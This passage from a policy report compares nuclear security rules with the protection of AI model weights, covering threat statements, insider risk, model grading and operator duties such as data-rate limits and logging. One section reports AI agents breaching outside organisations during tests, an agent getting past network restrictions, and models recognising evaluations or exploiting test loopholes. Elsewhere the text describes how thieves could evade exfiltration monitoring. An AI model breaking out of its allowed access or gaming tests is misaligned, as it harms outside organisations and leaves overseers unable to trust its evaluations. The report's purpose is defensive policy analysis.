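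The draft also gives the company several powers that a nuclear regulator would keep for itself. The company designates the models that need SL5 protection, and its own chief security officer or site manager may certify that the building meets the requirements. This is hard to avoid in a private standard, but a government that adopted the draft would have to put someone independent in that role.

### The Security Goal in the EU Code

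The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), comes closest to a threat statement with legal relevance. It describes how companies that sign it will meet their duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, including the duty to protect the most capable models and the infrastructure they run on.

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". It must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

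The Code does not mention states. It covers a foreign intelligence service only if the company counts that service among the "other expected threat actors". The developer of a leading model might struggle to argue that no government wants the model, but the Code does not require it to prepare for a government or specify how strong an operation it must withstand. This is like letting a nuclear operator write its own design basis threat (DBT), which the regulator then reads.

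A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report describing its Security Goal, its security measures and how those measures meet the goal. The Code mentions RAND's 2024 study as guidance the company may compare itself with. But the report isn't due until the company places the model on the market, and a developer may use a powerful model internally long before that.

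The Code is more specific about measures than about attackers. Under it, companies should keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, encrypt the weights and restrict entry to data centres. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This commitment does not require a company to protect a model if a more capable one is freely available for download.

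A regulator could ask for more by naming a minimum class of attacker that companies must withstand. *Safety Security Framework*, a template from the AI evaluation organisation METR, does this by calling for security that meets at least SL3. That level would protect against criminal syndicates and insiders but not against the standard operations of foreign intelligence agencies.

### How well are companies protected now?

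Outsiders know little about how well AI companies would withstand these attackers. RAND's 2024 study found at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. Many of its experts believed that companies had already adopted many of the measures in the lower security levels. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most frontier developers "might" already be taking the measures that the lower levels require to protect research ideas.

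*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable assessment, drawing on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. It concludes that AI companies, governments and other users of AI have yet to adopt systematic and lasting security practices, and that security is falling further behind as the use of AI spreads. The experts ranked methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important work to be done. Without accepted auditing methods, it is hard to check a company's claim to have reached SL3.

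These are expert opinions, and some of the authors have a stake in them. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and a fourth co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses this, and RAND told the independent reviewers about it before they began. The finding may well be right, but nobody has published test results showing how a leading developer fares against an OC4 attack.

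### The nuclear exclusion for enemy states

Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967), a company applying for a US licence to build and run a reactor need not design it to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether "a foreign government or other person". The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* applies the same exclusion to licences, site permits and standard designs under a separate part of the regulations.

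The rule removes only the duty to take measures for that specific purpose. It does not define "enemy", and "other person" covers more than governments, so an armed group working for a hostile state could arguably fall under both the exclusion and the DBT.

The exclusion makes sense for a reactor, because repelling an invasion is the job of the armed forces. An attack by a foreign army would also be easy to notice.

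The SL5 draft treats foreign states as the main adversary, and the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter them as the most important task. A rule like 10 CFR 50.13 would excuse AI companies from preparing for the attackers that most worry AI security researchers.

A state that wants a model will probably try to steal it secretly. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The armed forces cannot stop a theft that nobody has noticed, and they do not control the company's computers. Only the company can decide how many copies of the weights exist and which machines can access them.

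A duty to stop every state attack would go too far in the other direction. RAND's list of well-protected organisations that have suffered severe breaches includes American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme and American nuclear power plants. A law requiring an AI company to defeat any top-priority operation by a major power would set a standard that governments themselves have failed to meet, and the company could do everything reasonable and still break it.

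### Dividing the work between company and state

Nuclear law divides responsibility between the operator and the state largely by attacker, with the design basis threat (DBT) as the dividing line. For AI, dividing it by task would make more sense. The company controls its buildings, computers and staff, so it should carry out the protective measures there even when the expected attacker is a state. The government should provide what the company lacks the legal power or money to provide itself.

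Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments could share secret intelligence about planned attacks, help vet people for sensitive jobs and pay for security measures that no company could justify commercially. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies might get this help through classified contracts or new legislation. Deterrence is also the state's job, since a company cannot expel diplomats or impose sanctions.

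As an illustration, a government could assign duties in this way:

| Attackers | The company's duty | The state's duty |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC3, including insiders acting alone | Withstand them with its own resources | Investigate and prosecute |
| OC4 | Withstand them, and show a regulator how | Give warnings and help to vet staff |
| OC5 | Prepare the measures that take years, then detect, delay and report attacks | Deter the attacker, help with the response and share the cost |

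The OC4 row would be the hardest to settle. Although an operation's $10 million budget is small next to the billions a company spends on computing, the same state can mount more than 100 such operations each year. SL4 also requires sacrifices in speed and convenience that the company's researchers would notice every day. The OC5 row would need a firm limit on public money, or taxpayers could pay for security that a rich company would have bought anyway.

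A further drawback of government help is that a government that writes the DBT is unlikely to list itself among the attackers, although it may want the model as much as any foreign rival does. RAND's analysis assumes that the thief works for a foreign country, but it notes that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights if their own country's intelligence services are known to hack or raid targets at home.

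### Insiders

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. The two have little else in common. A researcher with a grudge may have no budget or hacking skill but already has a password and a badge. The grouping also makes it easy to overlook the most dangerous combination, an employee bribed, blackmailed or planted by a foreign intelligence service, who has both an insider's access and a state's support.

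The IAEA's nuclear security guidance handles this better by assuming that any attacker may have help from an insider. An AI threat statement could do the same by pairing each outside attacker with at least one cooperating employee. A company planning for OC4 would then have to assume that the 100 people working against it include at least one of its own employees.

The danger from insiders depends on what they can take. A researcher can't memorise two terabytes of weights but can remember an idea that makes training cheaper, and a rival with enough chips could gain a great deal from hearing it in a single conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect such ideas, which they call algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

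The study extends RAND's list to 44 methods of attack, including using former employees and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The 20 experts at its workshop considered espionage through people (human intelligence) the most serious threat. They worried about deliberate spies and about staff who give away secrets by accident in casual talk or at conferences. Some methods were feasible even for the weakest attackers because they depended on mistakes such as leaving passwords exposed.

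The main defence is to limit how much any one person knows, which slows down research that depends on people sharing what they find. A company might therefore aim to protect its weights at SL4 and accept less protection for its ideas. That choice would be defensible, but a regulator should know about it.

### Models that act outside their authorisation

Nuclear security has no rules for material that takes part in an attack, because nuclear material cannot act on its own. AI companies, however, now give models access to tools, accounts and other computers so that the models can work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A model with that access can do some of the damage that a disloyal employee could.

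In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI had stopped the run.

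A conventional threat statement would miss much of this because it describes people who attack the operator. In the July cases, the attacks began on the developers' side and hit other organisations. A DBT for AI would need to cover threats to the developer and threats that originate with it, including the possibility that a model copies its own weights to a machine outside the company.

Some of the texts have started to cover AI models as attackers. The EU Code counts theft or sabotage "carried out by models" as an insider threat, so signatories must protect against it. Thiergart and colleagues call it a distinct form of insider threat and expect many of their defences against states to help, but their first version contains no measures specific to it. In the rankings Gekker and colleagues compiled, rules for what AI agents may do in outside systems came third for importance, and studying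 how a model might attack the computers it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness.

Several defences against human insiders do not work on AI models. Background checks are no use for a model, and a model has no career to lose. A company may also run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a single fault can be present in thousands of insiders. However, a developer can repeatedly run the same test on the same model before giving it any access, which no employer can do with a person. A model that behaves well only under test would still pass, and the EU Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of risk.

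The company should bear nearly all of the duty to guard against its own model, because it chooses the model's tools, network connections and number of copies, and there is no foreign government for the state to deter. A regulator could borrow the method of nuclear sabotage assessments, which disregard existing protection. The company would assume that the model's training and instructions have failed, work out what the model could reach with the access it has, and decide from that how strongly to confine it.

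## Can AI models be graded as nuclear material is?

An inspector can weigh a laboratory's plutonium to determine how well the laboratory must protect it. At 2 kg, the plutonium enters Category I, regardless of how the laboratory's owner judges the risk. Weight works as a measure because anyone can check it and because more plutonium brings a thief closer to a bomb.

No measure of an AI model is both easy to establish and a good guide to the harm the model could do. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to count but indicates little about what the model can do. Tests of dangerous capability are a better guide to possible harm, but experts dispute the results. An estimate of the harm a thief could do with the model's weights would be the most useful measure, but it depends largely on guesswork.

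### Training compute

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

**6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

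A developer can work out how much compute a model will need before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers this a strong reason to use compute. He accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover those only after training or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen the model. Very large training runs also need expensive data centres, which are hard to hide.

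In their illustrative SAFE-AI regime, a proposed American law for AI security, Mitch and colleagues sort developers into three tiers by training compute:

| Tier | Training compute | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | A security plan against nation-state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP | A security plan that meets baseline standards, and yearly audits |
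| 3, low risk | Under 10²³ FLOP | Registration of models, baseline standards and self-certification |

The baseline standards could correspond roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels, and the extra standards for Tier 1 could correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4. A board appointed by the president would set the thresholds, and developers would report their own compute to the regulator.

Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would place GPT-2 in Tier 3 and GPT-4 in Tier 2. Tier 3 has no lower limit in the RAND table, so taken literally it would include a model a student trained for homework. The nuclear table leaves out plutonium in quantities of 15 grams or less, and a law based on the RAND tiers would need a similar minimum.

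Better algorithms are a harder problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four, and 10²³, the bottom of Tier 2, in less than seven. The limits for plutonium have stayed the same since 1980 because the amount needed for a bomb does not fall this quickly.

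A regulator could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, to keep it at the same level of danger. It would cover more developers each year, including universities and small companies that could not afford strong security. Belfield describes the opposite policy, a threshold that rises over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. This keeps the burden small but releases models from strict protection even though they are as dangerous as before. The choice depends on whether the danger lies in what a model can do or in its lead over other models. A rising threshold makes sense if defences improve as fast as AI does, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival builds a better one.

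Compute may also become a worse guide to capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks and letting it do more computing before it answers. A count that stops at the end of initial training misses both. Training data matters too, since a small model trained on virus genomes could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on films. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across many sites, would weaken the case for his proposals. A rough measure is good enough for his scheme, though, because crossing the threshold leads to closer scrutiny and tests.

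### Tested capability

A capability threshold describes something a model can do that calls for stronger protection. Testers check whether a model has reached one by giving it exam questions and practical tasks, or by comparing how well people do with and without its help.

Anthropic first tied such thresholds to security in 2023. For example, if a model could help make dangerous weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, instead separates what the company plans to do at each threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes the three thresholds most relevant to theft.

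| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the protections it already has | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses | Security at roughly SL4 |
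| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, and log and analyse all critical AI development work | Security at roughly SL4, with controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

A fourth threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, for instance by manipulating how a company trains its next model.

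Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its previous policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but it means that a model's grade no longer determines its protection. The nuclear equivalent would be a plutonium store whose operator placed its material in Category I, recommended Category I protection for everyone, and built what it considered achievable.

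The recommendation of SL4 for automated research also has a gap. Anthropic wants developers to show that even thieves backed by top-tier states could not do much more harm by stealing the weights, but RAND designed SL5, not SL4, for those states' highest-priority operations. In its announcement of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic cites RAND's view that SL5 is not yet possible, which may explain the lower recommendation.

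The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Critical level therefore deals with theft from the developer's own computers, which a rule about release would not cover. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

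The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each capability threshold. The level is about SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with biological or computer attacks, and about SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of an AI research team. This pairing of capabilities with security levels comes closest to the nuclear table.

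### A suspected threshold at OpenAI

A developer can apply stricter controls before a test settles whether a model has reached a given level. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for computer attacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level.

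If OpenAI had waited for that decision, the work could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days. A thief needs only one copy, so protection that begins after confirmation may begin too late. The pause applied only to work that fell short of the controls, which made it less disruptive than stopping the whole project. But OpenAI chose the threshold, judged the evidence and decided which controls were strong enough. Outsiders can see that it acted on a suspicion, but they can't tell whether its response was proportionate to the danger.

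### What a test score means

A test of the product that customers use may be a poor measure of the capabilities a thief would get. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges. With the normal restrictions, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the restrictions for approved defenders, four attempts succeeded. With the looser restrictions for approved teams that simulate attacks, safeguards blocked no attempts and 34 succeeded.

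The model was the same each time. A grade for protecting the weights should start from the 34, because a thief can run a stolen copy without Anthropic's filters. Nuclear analysts likewise ignore guards and fences when they assess how much damage a saboteur could do.

Even a test without restrictions may not determine a model's grade. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. By February 2026, its models had passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

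### Estimated harm

A government could instead grade a model by how much harm would follow if someone stole it. The closest nuclear precedent is the sabotage scale, which grades a facility by the harm an attack there could do.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues for this approach in criticising one of Anthropic's early thresholds. A model would reach that threshold if it succeeded at least 10 per cent of the time on at least half of a set of tasks. The institute objects that such a score is hard to translate into risk to society. It would define thresholds by absolute risk, for example a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI.

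This measures what matters to the public, and it could cover dangers that nobody has yet designed a test for. It also makes governments state how much risk they will accept. Its weakness is that the inputs are hard to estimate for AI. Engineers can calculate how far radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor under given weather conditions, but the harm from stolen weights depends on who gets them, what those people want, what else they need and whether anyone stops them. Mitch and colleagues found hardly any precedent for serious public harm from an AI company's security lapse, so past incidents are little help.

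Different kinds of harm are also hard to add up. A terrorist might use a model's weights to make a weapon, while a foreign government might use them to speed up its own AI research and hurt nobody directly. Anyone combining these harms into a single number would have to weigh deaths against a shift in military power, which is a political judgement.

### One model, three grades

The trillion-weight model from the compute calculation shows how the measures can disagree. The test results and probabilities below are invented.

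A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls just short of Tier 1. Suppose the developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to refine it. If the regulator counts the refining as training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the refined model enters Tier 1; otherwise it stays in Tier 2.

The model passes nearly all the quick biology tests, and people with basic technical training plan laboratory work better with its help. The developer concludes that the model could significantly help them make a known biological weapon. A panel of specialists cannot agree whether the model could also replace an expert in designing a novel one.

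To estimate the harm, analysts assume that someone has stolen the weights. They estimate a 2 per cent chance that anyone with a copy will try to make a catastrophic biological weapon. Their best guess is that the model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, with a reasonable range of 0.5 to 20. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of catastrophe of 0.1 percentage points, with a range of 0.01 to 0.4. Suppose the government has adopted the institute's figure of 0.01 percentage points as its limit.

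| Measure | Result | Protection it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Tier 2 or Tier 1, so roughly SL3 or up to SL4 |
| Tested capability | Known weapons: threshold reached. Novel weapons: disputed | Precautions against opportunistic theft, or roughly SL4 |
| Estimated harm | 0.01 to 0.4 percentage points | At the limit, or up to 40 times above it |

The compute grade depends on an accounting rule, the capability grade depends on a question that specialists disagree about, and the harm estimate depends on a guess about how much the model helps. More careful measurement would settle only some of this, because the developer can count its compute exactly and still not know whether to build for SL3 or SL4.

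The three measures are more useful for different purposes than as competing ways to grade a model. Compute can show which models need testing, because developers know it in advance and regulators can check it. Test results can then determine how much protection each model needs. Estimates of harm can help a government decide where to set the capability thresholds, since a range as wide as 0.01 to 0.4 is more tolerable in a policy debate than in an inspection. Under this arrangement, the trillion-weight model would not be in a lower tier just because it had used 10 per cent less compute than the limit.

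A model with dangerous skills would still go untested if it fell below the compute threshold. The regulator could reduce this gap by also requiring tests for models trained on sensitive biological data, whatever their size.

### Who sets the grade

An AI company that grades its own models has a reason to grade them low, because strong security costs money and slows research. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that legal experts worry shareholder pressure could cloud such decisions. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company might fail to identify which capabilities need restriction.

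Nuclear operators weigh their own material too, but they do not write the category table, so an operator cannot raise the 2 kg threshold for Category I plutonium when its stock approaches that amount. AI companies both assess their own models and set the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of changes to its policy. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security part of those protections had to stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's control. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic announced both changes, and either may have been sensible.

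Companies sometimes give their own models a high risk grade. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. The filing came nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a reassuring result might have suited the company better. But a company selling shares can be sued for hiding a serious risk from investors, so the filing is weak evidence of how Anthropic would grade a model in private.

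The better answer to the objection is to give the decisions to different bodies. A public body could write the thresholds, the company could run the first tests, and independent testers could repeat the important ones. Anthropic itself favours having outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with regulators able to block training as well as release.

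Public thresholds would still need people who understand the tests, and most of them work for the companies. A government could also come under pressure to grade its national champions leniently. Even so, a company would have to argue for a lower threshold in public instead of editing its own document.

### When tests miss an ability

Testers can miss a model's capabilities by asking the wrong questions, whereas weighing half a kilogram of plutonium doesn't depend on what the inspector asks. In reviewing its first year of testing, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques that a thief could use to get the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

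A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

One reply is to reverse the burden of proof and apply the stricter grade unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI did much the same with Astra. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This approach protects against inconclusive tests, but it doesn't help when a test gives a clear but wrong result.

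Requiring the stricter grade whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability also becomes expensive as models improve. Developers can rule out fewer of these capabilities, so eventually nearly every frontier model could get the highest grade, and grading would no longer help a company decide where to spend its security budget. A regulator could limit this by requiring the stricter grade for a fixed period, say six months, while independent testers try to determine whether the model has the capability.

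### Regrading over time

Nuclear material can also change category. Irradiated fuel may move up a category as its radioactivity decays, but physicists can calculate the date years ahead.

A model's abilities change less predictably. A developer may fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or connect it to a code editor, a web browser or laboratory software. A model that could only describe a computer attack may then be able to carry one out. The developer may make several such changes in a month, each too small to seem worth a new assessment.

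Testing on fixed dates is therefore not enough. A regulator could also require new tests after a set amount of further training, before the developer gives a model a new class of tools, and whenever someone discovers a much better way to use it. One of RAND's other illustrative regimes, which authorises models for government use, calls for reassessment after major updates. Anthropic took a less demanding approach in 2024, when it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six after finishing one round three days late. It argued, fairly, that the longer interval would prevent rushed testing, but six months is a long time for a model in active development.

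Regular tests cannot account for changes a thief makes to a stolen model. The thief can keep a copy for years and improve it with tools that did not exist when the developer graded the model, so the grade should include a margin for later improvement. Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer for further scaling, but the company later admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

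Grades should sometimes fall as well. If software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, a stolen copy becomes less useful. If grades never fall, operators will end up guarding old models as strictly as new ones. But lowering a grade should require stronger evidence than raising it, because the developer can't recall a copy stolen afterwards.

### Grading before the protection is ready

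Training a frontier model takes months, while secure buildings and specially designed chips can take years to produce. If the developer waits for the model's test results before starting on them, the model will have too little protection for much of its useful life.

The grade therefore must start as a forecast. Compute is useful for this forecast because the developer chooses it before training, and tests on smaller or earlier models can add some evidence. The developer can then build for the grade it expects the model to reach. Anthropic based its November announcement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

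The policy allows this kind of forecast, because the threshold is reached if Anthropic either observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and research by AI is a plausible cause. At that rate, two years of normal progress happen in one. If computing power and better algorithms together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, they would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate.

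If a forecast overestimates how dangerous a model will be, the developer wastes money protecting a harmless model, and if it underestimates the danger, a dangerous model is left in a building with too little security. The developer can correct an underestimate only by delaying the work or limiting what it does with the model until the protection is adequate.

Mathur reports that Anthropic decided at the end of November 2026 to move the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to improve protection of the weights. The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

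Six weeks may be enough time to restrict access to a computing cluster, but not to construct a building. Amodei described even a six-week delay as substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. A company that waited two years for a building could lose its entire lead, so it has to start construction well before it knows what grade its model will need.

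## What security duties would an AI company have as operator?

Once a model has a grade, its developer has to build protection to match and keep it working every day. Nuclear operators do this by writing a security plan, controlling who gets in, vetting staff, counting nuclear material, rehearsing for attacks and reporting what goes wrong. Most of these duties appear in Revision 5, the IAEA's advisory recommendations, which the agency is updating. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, wants the new version to draw on security advances in other industries (NTI, 2026).

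### A security plan before training starts

A nuclear operator needs the regulator's approval for its security plan before it can start work with dangerous material. Mitch and colleagues sketch a similar sequence for AI in their SAFE-AI regime. The developer registers its model and assesses the risk, the regulator assigns a tier, and the developer submits a security plan. The regulator then reviews and approves the plan and inspects the site, and audits continue for as long as the developer holds the model.

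For a reactor, the arrival of the first fuel is an obvious deadline for approval, but a model becomes useful gradually during training. Developers also save copies, called checkpoints, in case a training run fails. Someone who stole a checkpoint from the last week of training would have nearly the finished model. Approval therefore has to come before training, well ahead of the release date that triggers the security report under the EU Code.

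AI security plans would also go out of date faster than nuclear ones. US nuclear operators may change their plans without asking the regulator first if the change does not make protection less effective. The same rule could work for AI. A company could move its weights to a new cluster with identical controls and inform the regulator afterwards, but it would need approval before letting another 200 people copy them. If every change needed approval, the regulator would soon take longer to respond than any research company could wait.

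### Access, vetting and the two-person rule

The nested areas of a nuclear site have fairly close counterparts in computing. The office network corresponds to the outer area, the research cluster to the protected area, and the machines that store the weights to the inner area.

AI companies have an advantage over nuclear operators in limiting access. A technician who works on plutonium has to be in the room with it, but a researcher can question a model and run many experiments on it through an interface that never reveals the weights. A company can therefore let a thousand people use a model while giving only a few dozen the ability to copy its weights. Some work, such as repairing a failed training run, still requires direct access to the weights.

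Vetting is harder. At US nuclear power plants, anyone with unescorted access must pass a background check and a psychological assessment, and colleagues watch for worrying changes in behaviour. An AI company can check references and criminal records, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government vetting programmes, even without compulsory security rules. But government vetting tends to favour citizens, and AI companies recruit worldwide. Limiting government vetting to the few dozen people who can copy the weights would keep most of the benefit and exclude far fewer researchers.

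The two-person rule is less effective on a computer. In a plutonium store, the second worker sees what the first one does, but a second engineer usually sees only a request, and may approve a 400-line script late in the day without spotting the line that copies a file elsewhere. The rule works best for a short list of standard operations that an approver can easily check, such as moving one named file between two named machines.

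A company also has to decide whether an AI agent's approval counts as a second person's. If an engineer asks one copy of a model to write a script and another to review it, the two copies should not count as two people, because both may miss the same fault.

### How long it takes to copy a model out

*Securing AI Model Weights* and the SL5 draft both rely on limiting how fast data can leave, which delays a thief as a barrier does at a nuclear site. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) study that draws on 21 experts, explains that this suits weights because their size makes them hard to move out unnoticed.

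Stealing a file over a network takes at least the file's size divided by the connection's speed. A two-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB | Checks that would catch the thief in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | Every few hours |
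| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | Daily |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | Weekly |

The last column assumes that a check always reveals the transfer and that staff can cut the connection within an hour.

Even the lowest limit in the table, 10 megabits per second, is enough to answer several thousand customers at once. Text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so a connection at that limit could carry about 300,000 tokens a second. A large service would need more, and images or video would need far more.

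The 18.5-day figure applies to a full-size file leaving through one exit. A thief could first store each weight in four bits instead of 16, which usually makes a model only slightly worse. The file would shrink to half a terabyte and the time to 4.6 days. With four exits of the same speed, the thief would need about 28 hours. IAPS also warns of theft through covert channels and through the separate networks that administrators use to manage the machines. A limit on the main connection would not prevent either kind of theft, or stop a technician from carrying out a drive.

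A thief might send out stolen data at only a tenth of the permitted speed to hide it among the answers sent to customers. The theft would take 185 days, but weekly checks might never reveal it. A company should therefore test its limit on outgoing data speed as a nuclear operator tests a fence, by having a team try to get a dummy file out and recording when anyone notices.

### Accounting for something a thief can copy

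In nuclear accounting, a laboratory that starts the month with 10 kg of plutonium, receives 2 kg and ships 3 kg should have 9 kg left. If the scales show 8.9 kg, someone has to explain the missing 100 grams.

The same sum does not reveal a theft of weights. A company that had 12 copies of its model before the theft still has 12 intact copies afterwards. A checksum, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, will also match, because reading a file does not alter it. Checksums do help against sabotage, because they reveal tampering with a finished model.

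The nearest substitute is to track access and traffic. The company can record every place that holds a copy, log each time someone reads one, and compare the data that leaves with the data it meant to send. If 900 gigabytes left the secure machines in a month and customers' answers account for only 850, someone has to explain the other 50. This is a weaker check than weighing plutonium because an intruder who controls the machines may be able to edit the logs, so the logs should go to a separate system that the machines' administrators cannot change.

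Recovering stolen model weights also means less than recovering lost nuclear material. American nuclear operators must report when they recover a lost shipment of the most sensitive material, because they then know where it is. If police find stolen weights on a thief's computer, the company learns who took them but not how many other copies exist.

### Layers that fail together

Each of these measures can fail, so an operator needs several, an approach called defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early attempt to apply it to AI.

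An accident in January 1961 illustrates the danger of relying on too few layers of protection. An American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, so only a low-voltage switch was left to prevent a nuclear explosion.

Goldsboro was a safety accident, but security layers can fail together in the same way. An AI company may encrypt its weights, restrict access to them and log every use. If one administrator's account controls all three systems, a thief who gets the password to that account can defeat them all. Meeting RAND's SL4 requirement of four independent layers is therefore much harder than installing four security products.

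Ee and colleagues propose three ways of finding missing layers. A company can list the jobs that its security has to do, go through the stages of a model's life, or work from the methods that attackers use. If the concern is stolen weights, the company might find through the first approach that nobody is in charge of countering insider threats, through the second that checkpoints have less protection than the finished model, and through the third that it has no defence against someone measuring a chip's electrical signals. The researchers recommend starting with the list of jobs because it was the most developed of the three.

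An assessment of the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 found gaps in risk governance, in reviews before release, and in monitoring and incident response afterwards. It also noted that AI had no equivalent of NIST's catalogue of about 1,000 security controls, a gap the SL5 draft has since begun to fill.

### Security culture and contingency plans

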